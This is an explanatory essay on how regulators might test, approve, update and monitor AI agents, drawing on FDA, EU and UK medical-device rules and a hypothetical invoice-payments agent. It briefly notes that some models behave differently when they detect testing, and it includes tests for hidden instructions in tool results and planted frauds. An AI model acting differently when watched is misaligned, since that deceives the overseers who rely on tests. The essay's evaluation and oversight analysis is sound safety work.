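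The second part is noticing when a tool has failed. Suppose the agent tells the bank to pay a supplier $400 and the connection drops before a reply arrives. The bank may have already made the payment. If the agent tries again, the supplier may get $800, so the agent should first look up the payment by its reference number. A failure would be harder to notice if a purchase-order database returned an empty list during an outage. An agent could take that to mean that no order exists and accuse an honest supplier of fraud. Testers can create such faults in a copy of the company's systems by delaying replies, removing records and making balances contradict each other.

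The third part is stopping for a person's approval before an action that nobody can undo. Testers first need a list of those actions, such as a payment to a new account or an email that accepts a higher price. They check that the agent stops every time, that its request describes the action accurately, and that nothing happens until someone answers. They should also count unnecessary stops, which make reviewers less careful. Even if the agent passes, the company's banking software should enforce the stop.

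Checking only the final result would miss many of these faults. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, recommends in its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* that developers report an agent's completion rate together with measures of the steps it took and the policies it followed. Otherwise, an agent that paid the right supplier the right amount would pass even if it also sent the company's bank password to an outside website.

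Public benchmarks may not be good enough for deciding whether to release an agent. MLCommons (2025), a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, found that existing tests for agents were not designed to inform real deployment decisions, especially where errors could have severe consequences. Popular tests can also end up in a model's training data, in which case a high score partly reflects training on the questions.

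### Who marks the test, and what counts as a pass

The FDA's paper recommends setting the test methods and pass criteria in advance and using graders who are independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer. A language model could also be the grader under the same conditions. Innolitics, which sells help with FDA submissions, welcomes this because people could grade 1,000 reports and a model trained on their grades could do the next 9,000. This would save work, but two models can have the same weaknesses, so people would still need to check a sample of the grades, including some of the passes.

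The pass mark is more contentious. The FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or a "median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Wilson Sonsini adds that the agency is considering two other comparisons. One would measure a clinician and device working together, if people will use the device that way. The other would compare the device with what patients would otherwise get, which might be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all.

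The median clerk is a weak standard for an agent that acts at scale. If a clerk at one of a hundred companies misunderstands a discount clause, the mistake affects only that clerk's invoices. If all hundred companies use an agent that misunderstands the clause, the mistake affects all of them on the same day. The agent could perform better on average than the median clerk and still cause a larger loss at once. A regulator should therefore set a separate limit on severe errors that a good average cannot offset.

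Lenz doubts that much of this is new, because benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, which device makers already do. She thinks the FDA has left out the earlier question of how a maker should specify what a product with variable outputs is supposed to do. Without that specification, the maker has no basis for its pass criteria. This is a good objection, and it applies to agents generally. For example, a company can't test whether an agent pays suppliers correctly until the company has decided what to do about part-deliveries, disputed freight charges and unreadable invoices.

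The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. The Chamber wants tests of the particular tasks a product will perform. The two sides may disagree less than it seems, since the FDA would choose elements to suit the intended use. But the Chamber is right that a good average across ten elements could hide failure at the one task that matters.

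### From old records to a live trial

The FDA has noted that makers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing real-world conditions, Medical Device Network reports. Clinical confirmation is meant to fill that gap. The discussion paper describes five forms, which Innolitics presents in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

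1. **Retrospective evaluation** runs the device on data from real past patients, with some artificial cases where data are scarce. For the payments agent, the developer would use last year's invoices. It is cheap, but the old files contain only what the clerks looked up at the time. If the agent asks for a document that nobody fetched, the test can't supply it.
2. **Shadow deployment** runs the device on live cases but keeps its outputs away from patient care.
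3. **Standardised patient interactions** use trained actors who present a prepared case. Testers of the payments agent could pose as suppliers, including one who sends a convincing request to change a bank account.
4. **Clinician adjudication** has clinicians judge the device's work on real cases, sometimes without knowing whether it came from a person or a machine.
5. **A prospective study** uses the device in actual care and measures what happens, if necessary by assigning patients at random. A company could let the agent pay a random half of the eligible invoices below $500 and compare errors and delays with the other half.

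The agency would not require a prospective study for every device. It also asks how large these studies should be. For software that acts, a regulator should probably treat the first and fourth forms as preliminary. They show whether decisions look right, but not how the system responds when its own actions change the situation.

### Shadow deployment step by step

Arnold & Porter describes shadow deployment as running a device in a live workflow without affecting patient care. With the payments agent, it could work like this:

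1. The developer freezes the version under test, and the company writes down what will count as an error and how many it will accept.
2. Each new invoice goes to both the clerk and the agent. The agent can read the real records, but its payments and emails go to a simulated bank and mailbox that record them and send nothing.
3. The clerk works as usual and can't see the agent's decisions. Otherwise the clerk might copy them, and agreement between the two would mean little.
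4. Software compares the two decisions. An experienced accountant examines every disagreement without knowing which decision was the agent's, plus a random sample of agreements, because both may have made the same mistake.
5. The company waits long enough for complaints and credit notes to arrive, then counts errors by type and cost.

The company could collect 3,000 decisions in six to seven working days without risking its money. The test also covers the invoices the company actually receives, including smudged and incomplete ones that a developer might not think to put in a benchmark.

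But shadow testing suits systems that advise better than systems that act. If the agent tries to email a supplier about 20 missing parts, the supplier never gets the message and can't answer. The testers can invent a reply or end the case, and either way they learn little about the later steps. A shadow test also can't show whether clerks become careless once they depend on the agent, or whether fraudsters learn to exploit it. The Chamber has asked the FDA for examples of when shadow results would be reliable enough to support approval. For an acting system, a sensible use of shadow results would be to decide whether a small live trial is safe to begin.

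### Licensing AI as if it were a clinician

Several groups would take the comparison with doctors further. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, raised the idea while Congress was considering a bill to let AI prescribe without human sign-off. They noted that the FDA had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a more detailed plan in JAMA in April 2026. Bergman explained it to Penn LDI with the example of an AI system that provides primary care at a rural clinic with few or no doctors. The system would first have to match or beat the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and pass any relevant specialty exams. Like a new doctor in residency, it would then see a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases.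 A licence would cover a defined scope in that setting, which might include taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing alone. It would need renewal every year or two. Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight to run the scheme, paid for by developers' fees.

Bakul Patel, a Google executive who used to lead digital health at the FDA, and David Blumenthal of Harvard propose a looser version. They also want exams, supervised practice and periodic recertification, but call this an oversight mechanism and not a regulatory scheme (Craven, 2026, *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*). They leave open whether the FDA or a new public-private board would certify the tools. Oscar Freyer and colleagues, writing in Nature Medicine in 2025, see professional-style regulation as a long-term option for medical agents. They would grant an agent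 autonomy only after it has completed structured training and shown that it performs safely, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Agents*.

The best feature of these plans is that they let a system do more as evidence accumulates. Their weakest part is the exam. Digital Health Insights notes that an early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the US licensing exam in 2023, but nobody concluded that it was ready to treat patients. A human candidate's score is informative partly because the candidate has also spent years on hospital wards under supervision. A language model can answer questions correctly and still act wrongly. In the tests by Weissman and colleagues, GPT-4 gave sound advice but ignored its instructions. A licensing exam would have rewarded the advice without revealing the failure to follow instructions. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they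 are being tested.

Bergman's plan partly answers this objection, because passing the exam leads only to supervised practice. But that stage depends on reviewers catching mistakes, and the experiments with wrong advice give little reason to assume they will. Chevon Rariy, a doctor on the FDA's digital health advisory committee, told Craven it isn't realistic to ask burnt-out clinicians to audit every output.

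Proposals differ on who should write the tests. Bergman would involve the organisations that accredit hospitals and medical training, along with the specialty boards. The Chamber wants industry and standards bodies to help develop the tests, while Bressman warns states against letting model developers set the terms. Rittenberg and Perlis (2025) find licensing more flexible than current regulation but doubt whether the necessary expertise will develop. Developers know best how their systems fail, so a regulator needs their help, but developers shouldn't choose the final questions or see them beforehand. The FDA is considering whether independent organisations could hold secret test data, which would also keep the questions out of training sets.

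A licensing body's rules matter as much as the questions it asks. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would create a board that licenses clinical AI by type and level of autonomy. The board would need a two-thirds vote to restrict what AI may do or to limit market entry. This is backwards for a safety regulator, because a minority of members could block a new restriction even after evidence of harm.

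It is also unclear whether the FDA could adopt such a scheme by itself. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices able to do a doctor's job. The FDA has avoided the issue by saying its paper doesn't address legal authority. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments, and that their advice varied widely.

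### The UK's AI Airlock

The United Kingdom has run an experiment to find out which tests are needed. In 2024 its device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), opened a regulatory sandbox called the AI Airlock. Companies in the sandbox work through a difficult regulatory problem with the agency, approved bodies and experts from the National Health Service. Taking part doesn't authorize a product for sale.

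The first pilot ran until spring 2025 and covered four products. Philips examined software that writes the summary section of a radiology report. Automedica worked on a language model that answers clinicians' questions using passages retrieved from approved guidelines. Lenus looked at how to explain risk predictions for patients with chronic lung disease, and Newton's Tree looked at how to monitor AI products across hospitals.

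The pilots mainly found gaps in the rules. Existing standards gave companies too little specific guidance on how to measure invented statements, how much explanation a clinician needs, and how to detect a decline in performance after release. A regulator of AI agents would probably find similar gaps, which are useful to know about before writing rules. The MHRA chose seven more products for a second round in 2025.

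The sandbox took four products and then seven, very few compared with the more than 1,600 on the FDA's list. Freyer and colleagues consider sandboxes in general too resource-intensive for widespread use. A sandbox for payments agents would therefore be most valuable if it produced something reusable, such as a simulated bank and a secret collection of real fraud attempts that later developers' agents had to be tested on.

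### How many tests the payments agent needs

Suppose a regulator wants the company to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the agent's invoices lead to a harmful action, such as a payment to the wrong account. Each trial is one complete invoice. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5% when *p* is 0.001:

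0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ 2,995

The company therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a single harmful action. If one occurs, it needs about 4,700 trials in total for the same assurance, provided that it planned for this in advance and didn't just keep testing until the results looked good.

Even a good agent may fail such a test. If its true rate of harmful payments is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without harm. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. Passing also provides limited reassurance, because a rate of 1 in 1,000 still allows ten harmful payments a month at this company. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 clean trials, or 30 months of invoices. Spending limits are a much cheaper way to reduce the possible loss.

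The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Invoices often aren't independent. Suppose the 3,000 test invoices come from 60 suppliers, and the agent handles each supplier's standard form either always correctly or always wrongly. The company then has only 60 independent trials, and a perfect result shows that the agent mishandles fewer than about 5% of suppliers. Running 300 invoices ten times each doesn't make 3,000 independent trials either. The agent's memory can also make trials dependent, because a wrong note about one supplier may affect every later invoice from that supplier.

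The second assumption fails when dangers are rare. If 1 invoice in 2,000 is fraudulent, a test on 3,000 ordinary invoices will include only one or two frauds, so the company should test fraud separately with planted cases. If the agent stops all of 300 varied attempts, its true failure rate on that kind of fraud is probably below 1%. But fraudsters don't choose their attempts at random, and they will repeat any trick that works.

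Small error rates at each step compound over a long task. An ordinary invoice may take the agent five steps, but a disputed one might take 20, including searches, emails and a revised payment. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole 20-step task succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

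An agent's reliability on complete tasks depends on whether its steps fail on the same tasks. Suppose an agent handles each disputed invoice in 20 steps, and each step has a 99% success rate. If 1% of the invoices are unreadable and every step fails on those but never on the others, the agent completes 99% of its tasks. If no two steps fail on the same invoice, it completes 80%. A regulator therefore can't work out an agent's reliability from tests of its separate steps, and should ask for results on complete tasks.

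The simple calculation also leaves out recovery from errors. If the agent notices and corrects nine out of ten of its errors before going on, each step is effectively 99.9% reliable and a 20-step task succeeds 98% of the time. This is one reason to test for tool errors.

A task can fail without causing harm. If the company has 500 disputed invoices a month and the agent completes 82% of them, it fails on about 90. Suppose it stops and hands 89 of these to the clerk but pays one to the wrong account. It handled nearly all its failures safely, yet its rate of harm on disputed invoices is 1 in 500, twice what the regulator allows.

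## Approving changes in advance

A clean result in 3,000 trials is evidence only about the version of the payments agent that was tested. If the developer rewrites the agent's instructions, or the supplier replaces its language model, nobody has tested the agent that now pays the invoices. Many software companies release changes every week, so a regulator has to decide which ones it needs to review before release.

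US device law requires advance approval only for more significant changes. The maker of a 510(k)-cleared product needs a new clearance if it makes a major change to the intended use, or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For smaller changes, it only has to document the change in its own quality system. A maker can correct a misspelt button without applying, but retraining the model will often require a new application. If the FDA takes 90 days to review each application, a company that retrains its model every month and needs clearance each time would always have about three applications waiting.

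Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, report that the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead European manufacturers to leave a model unchanged after it goes on sale. This protects patients from bad updates but also prevents improvements, and the model can become less accurate as patients and equipment change.

### The US change-control plan

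Congress offered a way around this in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the device law. A maker can now include a change-control plan in its application, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the product. If a later change is consistent with the plan, the maker doesn't need a new application. The Congressional Research Service notes that the product must also remain safe and effective. The FDA explained in a webinar that section 515C covers every type of device, with or without software.

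A speaker from the consultancy Innolitics described such a plan to an FDA committee as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". In test-driven development, programmers write the tests before the code.

The details are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The agency reissued this guidance in August 2025, and the FDA's 2025 version recommends the same three parts. Suppose a program finds collapsed lungs on X-rays from two brands of machine, and its maker wants to add a third brand later. The plan would contain:

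1. **A description of modifications.** The maker lists each planned change and the performance it must achieve. Here, the change is to accept images from the third brand, and the requirement might be to find at least 90% of collapsed lungs on them.
2. **A modification protocol.** This sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The FDA wants test images that the model has never seen in training, generally from different hospitals. The maker also fixes the pass mark in advance and decides how it will tell users about the change.
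3. **An impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests deal with the risks. Retraining on the third brand could make the program worse on the first two, for example, so the maker would test all three.

A maker should also plan how to return to the previous version if an update goes wrong. Going back is only possible if the old version still works with the hospital's other software and the patient data recorded since the update.

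If the retrained model misses its pass mark, the maker can't release it under the plan. In the FDA's view, failing to follow the plan generally makes the product illegal to sell, and the agency can ask a court to stop sales or seize the product. But a maker may skip a planned change without penalty.

Under a plan, the FDA approves the tests in advance, and the maker runs them and judges whether an update passes. No one at the agency has to see the results before the update reaches patients, though the maker must keep them on file. This arrangement is reasonable if the tests are specific and the maker is honest, but it gives a regulator good reason to inspect the records of some updates afterwards.

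Section 515C also limits how far a product can change through a series of small updates. A competitor that uses the product as its predicate must compare its own device with the version the FDA originally authorised, without any changes made under the plan. The updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

### What a plan can't cover

The most important limit is intended use. In its clearance letter for UpDoc, the insulin-dosing app, the FDA warns that the company needs a new clearance if it departs from its plan in a way that makes a major change to the app's intended use. The X-ray program's maker could plan to add a brand of machine, but not to have the program start looking for pneumonia. Evidence that the program can find collapsed lungs is little evidence that it can find pneumonia, and the FDA would have had no chance to consider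 the harm from missing it.

In 2023, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published joint principles for plans that set out changes in advance. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, summarise the principles as requiring that changes be clearly defined, verifiable, based on risk and consistent with the original purpose. A promise to "improve the model using new data" would not meet these requirements because nobody could tell which updates it covered or whether they had succeeded.

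A maker also needs the FDA's authorisation before it can use a revised plan. Otherwise, a company whose update scored 88% could lower the pass mark from 90% to 88% and release the update.

### Locked, updated and continuously learning software

A locked model gives the same output for the same data until its maker releases a new version. With periodic updates, the maker retrains the model, tests it and releases it as another locked version. A continuously learning model changes itself in use, for example by adjusting to each patient's results, without anyone approving the individual changes.

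The FDA's guidance allows plans for automatic changes as well as manual ones. But in late 2024 an FDA official said the agency had not authorised any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive. Two years later, *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI after release, describes the devices on sale as generally locked. So medicine has plenty of experience with supervised updates but very little with software that keeps learning.

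Continuous learning leaves no obvious moment for testing a new version before patients depend on it. If a program learns separately at 200 hospitals, there will soon be 200 versions, and one may make mistakes that the others don't. The maker could have software test each change and block the bad ones, but the product's safety would then depend on that test. Freyer and colleagues argue that change-control plans can't accommodate open-ended learning, because the maker has to anticipate each change when applying for approval. They see the same problem in agents that consult databases whose contents change.

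The payments agent's behavior can change even if its language model is locked and nobody releases an update. The agent keeps notes about suppliers, and a note it writes in March can change a payment in April. A regulator could let the notes affect where the agent looks for documents, but not which accounts it may pay or how much.

Few AI-enabled medical devices have a plan even for ordinary updates. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found that 43 of 794 such devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 72% of those plans had public descriptions of all the main elements: the changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would hear about updates.

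*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 170 devices with plans up to April 2026, apparently including many without AI. Of these, 34 were AI devices for radiology, and the FDA cleared 22 of the 34 in 2025. Most of the planned changes involved retraining on new data, working with more equipment or improving the algorithm. The FDA's database didn't match its summaries of individual products for 9 of the 34, so counting the plans took some manual checking.

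Nobody has established why uptake is so low. Dabek and colleagues conclude that makers face barriers that researchers have yet to identify. One possible reason is that a plan can complicate the first application. Healthcare Dive reports that if the FDA and the maker can't resolve problems with a plan, the maker can withdraw it and the agency may still authorise the device. A small company that needs to start selling might well prefer to withdraw the plan. The share is probably also low partly because the 794 devices include any whose makers don't expect to make significant changes and so don't need a plan.

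The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has used such a plan to update it. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for finding the disease and for correctly ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set. The maker also had to show that the new version was no worse than the old one for specific groups of patients.

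It is a good idea to test each update against both a fixed target and the previous version. If the only rule were that an update may be at most two percentage points worse than the version before it, a score could fall from 95% to 85% over five updates. A fixed target limits how far the score can fall, but a target of 85% alone would let a maker replace a version that scores 95% with one that scores 86%.

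### What UpDoc may change

UpDoc's plan is useful for regulators of agents because the app combines a conversational agent with fixed rules for dosing. The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces in its device database, mentions six categories of change but lists only five. The company's own summary also has five, and sets a limit on each:

| Category | Examples from the FDA's summary | Limit in the company's summary |
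| --- | --- | --- |
| Default values and definitions | Target range for fasting glucose; highest dose a clinician can set; symptoms that count as signs of low glucose | No change to the clinical decision logic |
| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins; dosing ranges from clinical guidelines | Only more insulins and their settings |
| Dosing features | Carbohydrate counting; doses that depend on the current glucose reading | Must fit within the cleared dosing logic |
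| Screens and languages | Spanish or Mandarin; new dashboards for clinicians | No change to the steps of safety-critical tasks |
| Ways of entering data | Apple HealthKit; a new glucose monitor; more voice commands | Same types and quality of data |

Some of these changes are fairly substantial. A higher maximum dose could do more harm if a clinician sets it wrongly, and carbohydrate counting adds a calculation that patients could get wrong, though d-Nav, the predicate, already offered it. It still isn't obvious how the company can add new dosing features "without altering core clinical decision-making", as the FDA's summary requires. The full plan may explain this, but the public summaries don't.

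Before each release, UpDoc must run automated tests to check that individual pieces of code work, that they work together, and that existing functions still work. The software must pass all of these tests, whatever the category of change. Clinical experts also review the changes, and the company tests them with users where the risk justifies it.

Requiring the software to pass every test is realistic because dosing must stay deterministic. If a test patient's correct dose was 22 units before an update that shouldn't affect dosing, it must still be 22 units afterwards. A language model can word a correct reply in many ways and will occasionally make a mistake, so a developer who had to pass every test might choose easy ones.

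Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly, with no errors in converting units. The rule is sensible for a glucose monitor, which sends a number. It is much harder to meet with speech, because no speech recognition system gets every patient's words right every time. The summary doesn't explain how the rule applies to voice commands.

Neither summary mentions replacing the language model. The deterministic dosing rules would limit the damage from a worse model, but they couldn't correct a glucose reading that the model had recorded wrongly. A regulator of agents could also require deterministic limits, but should separately require tests of whatever supplies the information those limits use.

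### Planned changes under EU law

Unlike section 515C, the EU's AI Act also covers high-risk AI systems outside medicine, though an agent that pays suppliers probably wouldn't be classed as high-risk. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose.

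Under the Act, changes that the provider fixed in advance and described in its technical documentation don't count as substantial. This resembles the American plan, but Khan and Saeed point out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the provider must give. A cautious provider might describe one particular kind of retraining and its pass mark, while another might reserve the right to retrain on any suitable data. It is unclear whether an assessor would have to object to the broader description.

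Khan and Saeed propose treating retraining as a substantial change if it alters clinically relevant performance that the provider has documented. This would protect patients from unexpected changes. Applied literally, though, it would also require a new assessment when an unplanned update makes a product more accurate, which could discourage improvements.

EU device law does not provide for change-control plans. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding them, and lawmakers are still considering the proposal. Freyer and colleagues welcome the idea but note that, in the United States, a plan's flexibility depends in practice on what the regulator will accept. The EU has also postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for medical devices until August 2028, so the Act's rule on planned changes has not yet been tested in practice.

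### When the supplier changes the model

All these rules are written for a maker that decides when its product changes. A developer who builds an agent on another company's foundation model may not have that control. Hall Render notes that such a model can affect what a device refuses to do, how it formats its output and other characteristics that matter for safety. If the supplier changes any of these, the agent may behave differently even though its developer has changed nothing.

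Khan and Saeed give the example of a chatbot that decides how urgently patients need care. The supplier of the underlying model retrains it, and the chatbot begins to rank patients differently. Khan and Saeed propose that the chatbot's provider test the chatbot again, compare the results with the earlier ones, inform the notified body and return to the last validated version in the meantime. This is a good plan if the old version is still available, but the supplier may already have withdrawn it.

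Version pinning reduces this risk. The developer's software requests one exact, dated version of the model instead of the newest one, so a new release has no effect until the developer chooses to adopt it. However, suppliers eventually retire old versions, which forces the developer to switch by a certain date. A supplier may also change the safety filters or other software around the model without changing the version number. The developer can avoid both problems by running a model with published weights on its own servers, but it then has to find and fix the model's faults itself.

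A notice clause in the contract requires the supplier to announce changes in advance, and the notice has to be long enough for testing. The hypothetical company needs six to seven working days to collect 3,000 new invoices for a shadow test, then more time for complaints to arrive and for the developer to fix any problems. Two weeks' notice would be too short, and 90 days would be comfortable. The contract should also require the supplier to keep the old version available throughout the notice period. A small developer may not be able to get such terms from a large supplier.

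Repeated testing can catch changes that the supplier doesn't announce. In 2024 Innolitics proposed running a standard performance test every night to catch them, and asked the FDA whether that would be enough. A nightly test would quickly reveal that a model had begun refusing half its tasks. It would be worse at detecting small declines, because scores vary by chance from night to night. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each night, it would also produce about 18 false alarms a year.

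The FDA hasn't settled how to regulate such changes. In its August 2026 discussion paper, it considers options ranging from a note in the device maker's own records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect, according to Arnold & Porter. The agency also asks how makers should detect changes in other companies' models, and mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers, Covington reports. Lenz writes that current quality rules require new checks when a maker changes the design, but that a generative product may change continuously, or perform worse without any distinct change.

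The paper also suggests a voluntary "master file" for foundation models. The supplier would give the FDA confidential information about its model. With the supplier's permission, device makers could then refer to the file without seeing its contents. Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026) compares this to the FDA's practice with drug capsules. A capsule maker may want to keep its ingredients secret from the drug company that buys the capsules, but the FDA needs to know them to assess the drug.

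According to Innolitics, the FDA would like the file to include the model's design, the sources of its training data, known failures in health care, safety measures and a commitment to announce updates. The file wouldn't amount to approval of the model. Each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

The main objection is that suppliers have little reason to take part, and the FDA acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose". A capsule maker would lose its drug company customers if it refused to cooperate, but a foundation model supplier can sell to almost anyone, so medical devices may bring in only a small part of its revenue. Innolitics thinks a file could still help a supplier stand out. That might persuade a supplier that wants more health care customers, but probably not one that worries about trade secrets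 or liability.

The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give documentation to the companies that build on those models. But Khan and Saeed warn that a company may be unable to make its supplier comply, especially if the supplier is outside the EU. They recommend making the documents a condition of purchase.

For an agent that acts, the supplier's promise to announce updates is probably the most valuable part of the file. The developer can test the finished agent without knowing how the supplier trained the model, but can't schedule the test unless it knows the model is about to change.

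### How many cases it takes to notice a decline

Suppose the current version of the payments agent handles 95% of invoices correctly, and a new version handles 93%. At 10,000 invoices a month, that means 200 more mistakes. The developer tests each version on a separate random sample, accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the two are equally good, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Each version then needs *n* cases:

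*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,740

In the formula, 1.645 corresponds to the 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.842 to the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket reflects how much the two scores vary by chance, and 0.02 is the size of the fall. Detecting a smaller fall takes many more cases. The developer would need about 6,400 cases per version to detect a fall from 95% to 94%.

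Testing both versions on the same invoices usually takes fewer cases, because differences in difficulty between the samples no longer matter. If only the new version were wrong on 3% of the invoices, and only the old version on 1%, about 620 invoices would be enough. The developer should replace some of them regularly, or it may end up improving the agent's performance only on those invoices.

Even samples of this size are hard to collect for rare kinds of work. The company has only 500 disputed invoices a month, so it would need three and a half months to collect 1,740 of them. If the supplier releases a new model every two months, the company would never finish testing one version on new disputes before the next arrived. It could add old disputes, but testing on those has the same gaps as any test on past records.

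A rule that blocks an update only if testing finds a significant decline also rewards weak tests. With 200 cases per version, the developer would have only about a 21% chance of detecting the same two-point fall, and the worse version would usually pass. A regulator should instead make the developer show that the new version is less than two points worse. If the versions are equally good, the developer needs about 1,470 cases per version for an 80% chance of passing, and is more likely to fail with fewer.

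The regulator should also limit repeated attempts. A version that is exactly two points worse has about a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the developer tries ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

### A one-page plan for the payments agent

Suppose a regulator has approved the agent to pay invoices of up to $500 from established suppliers whose bank details haven't changed. The banking software enforces this limit, along with a daily limit and a limit per supplier. The plan could read as follows:

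| Change | Allowed under the plan | Test before release | Release and rollback | Needs fresh approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New model version | A pinned version with the same tools, permissions and limits | Less than two points worse than the originally approved version; no harmful action in 3,000 shadow invoices; stops 300 planted frauds | 5% of payments for two weeks, then all; the old version stays available for 60 days | If the new version needs wider permissions, or fails the test twice |
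| New tool | Tools that only read information, such as a courier's delivery records | Handles missing, late and false data; ignores instructions hidden in the results | One department first; the company can switch the tool off at once | Any tool that can send, edit, delete or pay |
| Higher spending limit | Up to $1,000, then up to $2,000 | The clerk checks 300 proposed payments in the new price range and finds no serious error | One step at a time; back to the previous limit after any serious error | Any limit above $2,000 |

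Some requests clearly fall outside the plan. A tool that lets the agent edit suppliers' bank details needs fresh approval, because the agent could use it to redirect payments. Raising the limit to $50,000 also needs fresh approval, since one mistake could cost a hundred times as much as under the original limit. The company would also need fresh approval to let the agent pay wages, even with the same model, tools and limits, because that would be a new intended use.

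The developer compares the new model with the originally approved version so that small declines can't add up over several updates. If the supplier has retired the original model, the developer can use that model's recorded score, but will need more test cases because it can no longer run both versions on the same new invoices.

The company should make one change at a time or test the changes together. A new model might work with the old tools, and a new delivery database might work with the old model, but the new model could misread the new database's date format and treat delivered goods as undelivered.

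In medicine, the maker usually writes the plan and makes the changes. With the payments agent, the developer chooses the model, but the customer connects the tools and sets the spending limit in its own banking software. Both would therefore have to agree to the plan and tell each other before changing anything. If the customer raised the limit to $2,000 without telling the developer, the developer might release a new model that it had tested only on payments of up to $500.

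## Monitoring systems after release

A change-control plan covers only deliberate changes. The payments agent can also get worse even if nobody changes it, because suppliers adopt a new invoice format or fraudsters find a trick that works. Device agencies look for such problems through post-market surveillance, the collection and use of evidence about a product once it is in use. In the United States, most of that evidence consists of reports that something has already gone wrong.

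### Who reports what, and by when

US rules put most of the duty to report problems with medical devices on the maker. The maker must tell the FDA when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that the device has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if the malfunction happened again. Hospitals and nursing homes have a narrower duty to report, and doctors' offices have none, though doctors, nurses and patients can report voluntarily.

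Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, makers must report serious incidents, meaning those that directly or indirectly led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in health. Great Britain has applied similar definitions and the same reporting deadlines since 16 June 2025.

| Event | US maker | US hospital | Maker selling in the EU or Great Britain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 30 days | 10 working days, to the FDA and the maker | 10 days |
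| Serious injury | 30 days | 10 working days, to the maker | 15 days, or 10 if the injury was unexpected |
| Malfunction that could cause either | 30 days | No duty | 15 days |
| Urgent danger to public health | 5 working days | No separate deadline | 2 days |

The word "indirectly" matters because software seldom touches the patient. EU guidance gives late and wrong diagnoses as examples of indirect harm. The American phrase "contributed to" could cover the same cases, but a maker could more easily dispute that it applies.

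The FDA receives more than two million of these reports a year and publishes them in MAUDE, a database anyone can search. A report doesn't prove that the device caused the harm, and the FDA warns that many are incomplete or unverified. It also warns against using them to calculate how often a device fails, because nobody knows how many events went unreported or how often people used the device.

### Recalls, ordered studies and the European duty to look

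Under device law, a software update that corrects a health risk counts as a recall, even if nothing is sent back. The maker must report it to the FDA within 10 working days. Makers start nearly all recalls themselves, but the FDA can order one if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death.

The system can work well for software that acts. In early 2024, Tandem Diabetes Care learned that a new version of its phone app could crash and restart repeatedly, which drained the battery of the insulin pump that runs Control-IQ. The company recalled the app by telling users to install a corrected version. Users could easily notice when a pump stopped and knew whom to call, and by mid-April the company had received 224 reports of injuries and none of deaths.

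The FDA can also order a maker to study a product already on sale, under section 522 of the device law. This power covers Class II and III devices whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, along with some implants and devices for children. The maker must submit a plan within 30 days of the order and start the study within 15 months.

Studies that regulators order after a product's release can be slow to protect anyone. In January 2012 the FDA ordered studies of surgical mesh that doctors implanted through the vagina to treat pelvic organ prolapse. Many makers stopped selling the mesh instead of doing the studies. Surgeons went on implanting it until April 2019, when the FDA ordered the last makers to stop selling it because they hadn't shown that it was safe and effective enough.

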